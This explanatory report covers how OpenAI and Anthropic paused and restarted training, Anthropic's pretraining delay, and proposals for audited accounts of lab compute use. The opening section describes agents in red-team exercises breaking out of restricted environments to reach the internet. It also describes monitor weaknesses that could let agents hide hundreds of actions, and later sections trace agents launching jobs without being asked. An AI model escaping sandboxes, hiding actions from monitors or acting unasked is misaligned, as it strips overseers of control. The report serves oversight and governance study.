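Much of the evidence for restarting training came from AI agents. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and restarted training without internet access. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out other routes, and a team of agents might overlook the same weaknesses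 as the agents it was imitating.

On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

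Anthropic also made its own decisions to restart. It required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it returned to training. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. The company has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

People at OpenAI and Anthropic made the decisions to restart paused work, and none of the published accounts describes an agent doing so. The companies were under some commercial pressure. Axios noted in August that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that their different approaches to safety could affect when each released its next models.

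### Delays without an incident

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of restriction. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

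Postponing a large run can free a lot of compute for other work. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of the run it postponed. If the run needed 100,000 GPUs, about the scale OpenAI reported for Astra, a six-week delay would free about 100 million GPU-hours, enough for 87,500 early-code tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued and that Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

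Anthropic is also moving staff. Dozens of engineers have switched from making models more capable to security, monitoring and related work, and the company is moving more than 100 others. In the spring, it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If agents can carry on with most of a team's experiments, reassigning its staff will slow its research less than it once would have.

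Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The rule exempts safety, security and alignment research. Agents running on an older model could presumably continue the restricted research in the meantime, much as OpenAI's researchers turned to other models when they couldn't use Astra.

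*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article from December, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and when the pretraining delay ends. Outsiders also have only the company's statement as evidence for the original November date. But the article accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

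By late November, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing Axios, reports that staff at both were discussing whether to stop training more advanced models or keep future ones internal. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the week before. The two options would affect experiments very differently, because a lab could still run its research agents on an unreleased model. Anthropic says it will extend its own delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

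## How outsiders could check what a lab's compute is used for

Outsiders can't see what Anthropic's GPUs are doing while the company delays pretraining its next model, and can estimate only broad totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation estimates the compute that five developers use for research and for inference. Some labs rent most of their capacity from cloud companies, so the number of chips a lab owns can be very different from the number it uses. The estimates also count both safety experiments and attempts to make the next model more capable as research, so telling them apart requires the lab's own job records.

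### From job records to an account of purpose

A lab can use its records to report how much compute goes to each purpose. It first logs each workload, meaning a job or the running of a finished model, with its GPU-hours, the person responsible, the AI model involved and the type of work. It then classifies each workload by purpose, adds up the GPU-hours in each class and publishes the totals. The scheduler already records much of the information for the log. Classification is harder, because a job record doesn't include the reason for the job, and a lot of research has more than one purpose.

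Capabilities research tries to make models able to do more, while safety research tries to prevent them from causing harm. The table shows an invented lab that used 100,000 GPU-hours in a week, and whether each project counts as safety work under three possible rules:

| Project | GPU-hours | Any safety benefit is enough | Safety must be the main benefit | There must be no capabilities benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
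| Testing new training data | 82,000 | No | No | No |
| Training a model to admit when it is unsure (helps both equally) | 9,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Training an agent to ignore malicious instructions on web pages (mainly safety) | 5,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing monitors on planted faults | 4,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Safety's share** | | **18%** | **9%** | **4%** |

The lab ran the same jobs in all three cases, but its safety effort appears more than four times as large under the most generous rule as under the strictest. Two labs' percentages are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule.

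### Anthropic's first figures

In September 2026, Anthropic published a first account of what its compute is used for, alongside its figures on automation and monitoring. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. For research carried out by AI itself, the share that went to safety was 12 percent.

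Business Today also describes the 12 percent as safety's share of AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* dates the sample to July 13–20 but describes the figure as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. The second description is probably a misreading, since the other two accounts agree.

On the more likely reading, Anthropic did not disclose what share of its research compute went to AI-driven work, but the two percentages imply that the share was at most about half, assuming they refer to the same pool of compute. If the share was *a*, safety work within it took 0.12 × *a* of all research compute, which can't exceed the 0.06 that went to safety work in total. The share would have reached half only if the rest of Anthropic's research included no safety work.

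Anthropic called its estimates conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. In the invented table, the 9,000 GPU-hours spent training a model to admit uncertainty would move out of the safety total under this rule. The company also noted that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on processors.

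One week is also a small sample. If a lab used 6 of its 100 GPUs for safety and then added 50 GPUs for a large training run, safety's share would fall to 4 percent, although the safety teams had lost nothing. Regular figures would show whether July was typical. They could also have settled much of the dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of compute for superintelligence alignment, if OpenAI had defined in advance what counted toward the 20 percent.

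### Dean and Larsen's proposal

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 17, 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed that AI companies regularly publish accounts of how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify them. Companies could then slow AI development by moving compute from capabilities research to other uses, and outsiders could check that they had done so.

The log would cover all the compute a company uses. For a research job, it would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. When a model serves customers or staff, the log would record the model, the account that used it, how much text it processed, and whether the results fed into training. The company would also keep the transcript, unless it had agreed not to store the user's data.

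Dean and Larsen's log would show whether an agent had launched a job. Each research job's entry would link to the agent that started it, if any, and to any agents or workloads the job itself started. Entries for models used inside the company would link to the research jobs those models launched. If an agent started the six training runs in the early-code test, an auditor could trace each run to the agent and, if the company had kept the transcript, read whether the researcher had asked for that run or the agent had started it without being asked. An auditor couldn't do this with Harvard's scheduler records.

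But the public would not see this information. The proposed disclosure divides compute by purpose, not by who launched the jobs, so a lab would have to add a separate figure for jobs launched by agents.

AI systems and people would classify the workloads together. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer, which is the strictest rule in the invented table. The lab would convert its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and publish the conversion rates. If the rates weren't published, the lab could make its safety research look larger by giving too much weight to the older chips that research ran on.

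The company would also have to estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new ones not yet in service. Over two weeks, 100,000 GPUs can supply 33.6 million GPU-hours. If the log records 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million were idle or missing from the log. An auditor would need other evidence, such as the data centre's power use, to tell which.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company before and after it slows down:

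| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | about 1% (by subtraction) |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total, which includes customer use that feeds into training, falls from 66 to 20 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company earns revenue from chips it has taken away from research. This could make a slowdown easier for investors to accept.

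A company might publish an account of its compute use every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it classified as something other than capabilities research. It would choose these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute classified this way really belonged to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. If the fraction were 2 percent, the chance would be about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities research.

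### Errors and evasion

Dean and Larsen consider this basic method "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to get around it. The company might do capabilities research on compute outside the log, or describe it as something else. Executives could lie, or staff could mislead executives. Even if nobody lied deliberately, the numbers could become misleading if teams shaped their projects to fit the favoured categories.

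They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under this pressure, though this is an estimate for a proposed scheme rather than a trial result. The size of the error also depends on what the 6 percent is a share of. If it is 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports using 20 percent for capabilities research might really be using 26 percent, nearly a third more. If it is 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 21 percent.

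Larsen and Dean (2026) say, in a copy of the proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, that they published quickly because the matter was urgent and are not very confident in any one detail. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and that governments and companies should therefore use the year to set up a more durable policy.

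### Which work should count

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss how to classify AI companies' work. They want a definition that experts can apply without much disagreement and that still works when companies rename their projects. They also want it to be one where cutting the work it covers would slow AI progress.

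Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to spend compute on safety and on giving outsiders access to models, which spreads the models' benefits and knowledge of what they can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They are less concerned about misclassifying activities that use little compute, since those mistakes barely change the total.

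This caution could discourage work that makes models both safer and more useful. Under a 20 percent cap, such a project would have to compete for GPUs with projects that only make models more capable, and a lab might drop it and keep the purely commercial one. A looser definition would protect the mixed project, but it would also give every capabilities team a reason to find a safety benefit in its work. Larsen gave feedback on drafts of Westover and Sheffield's article, so the article is more a development of the proposal than an independent test of it.

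The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, favours giving companies incentives to move resources to safer research or to applications of existing models, but only if they pass a risk threshold. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. This avoids slowing research that may turn out to be harmless, but someone would still have to measure the research to know when a company had passed a threshold.

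Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs verified compute accounts, even if the plan doesn't limit compute directly. A company could obey almost any restriction on most of its chips and break it on the ones nobody monitors. To check Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, for example, an outsider would have to know which model the agents were using on every part of the cluster, including any chips the company had not declared.

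### What a share of compute can miss

Under a cap on the percentage of compute used for research, the amount used can still grow if the lab's total grows. The fall from 66 to 20 percent in Dean and Larsen's example cuts capabilities research to less than a third of its previous compute only if the company's total stays the same. If the total grew fourfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute has grown, then after about ten months 20 percent would be as many GPU-hours as the original 66 percent. Outsiders could see this if the lab reported total GPU-hours alongside the percentages.

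More efficient methods create a similar gap, because a lab that learns to train the same model with half the compute can make faster progress without using more GPU-hours. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a reply making this point from a METR employee who goes by Tenobrus and was speaking personally. The reply was about perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed as a measure for comparing developers. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions, so it captures gains in efficiency as well as compute. But thezvi objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that scores vary with the training data and with how each company divides text into pieces.

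*Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes the capital share of research spending as a metric. This is roughly the part that goes to things such as compute rather than people's work. An auditor could calculate it from a company's financial accounts without classifying computing jobs. The share would tend to rise if agents took over more of the research, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive, and it doesn't show what the research is for.

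### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the best public example of what outsiders can learn from a lab's internal data, although it concerned the speed of AI progress rather than the purpose of each computing job. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The data they saw included the test results of unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

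METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

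The estimate also depends on the data and the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could overstate the improvement.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of this number. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have reached about 1.2 without it. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, not by contributing on its own. In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence,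 partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This supports Tenobrus's objection. An outsider who watched only Anthropic's training compute would have seen no sign that progress had sped up. They might have got an earlier hint from a log that also recorded which jobs agents had launched, but they couldn't have learned from it how useful those jobs were.

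The visit also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it knew privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

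The factor of two probably mattered because Anthropic uses a warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the private estimate was to the threshold. Outside review can also lead a company to correct its public account. After examining Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version in line with the review.

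### Who controls what the public learns

According to thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic then redacted. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

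In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping research methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding a breakdown of compute by purpose, since a competitor learns little about how to train a better model from knowing that safety took 6 percent of compute.

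Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations on a lasting basis, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the compute split. McCandlish described this plan as separate from METR's review. Embedded evaluators could notice if Anthropic reclassified a project shortly before a disclosure, which a team that visits for eleven weeks could easily miss. Their value to the public would depend on whether they could publish a disputed figure without the company's consent.

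Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute accounts where false reporting is punished. They would start with the safety frameworks that AI developers publish under SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, and move the accounts as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or a regulation that directly requires them. They expect the risk of making a false statement to make chief executives and boards check their records more carefully. They also recommend that each account explicitly deny the main forms of evasion, such as capabilities research on undeclared compute. A company that did such work would then have made a specific false statement, which would be harder to defend than a generous choice of category for its compute.
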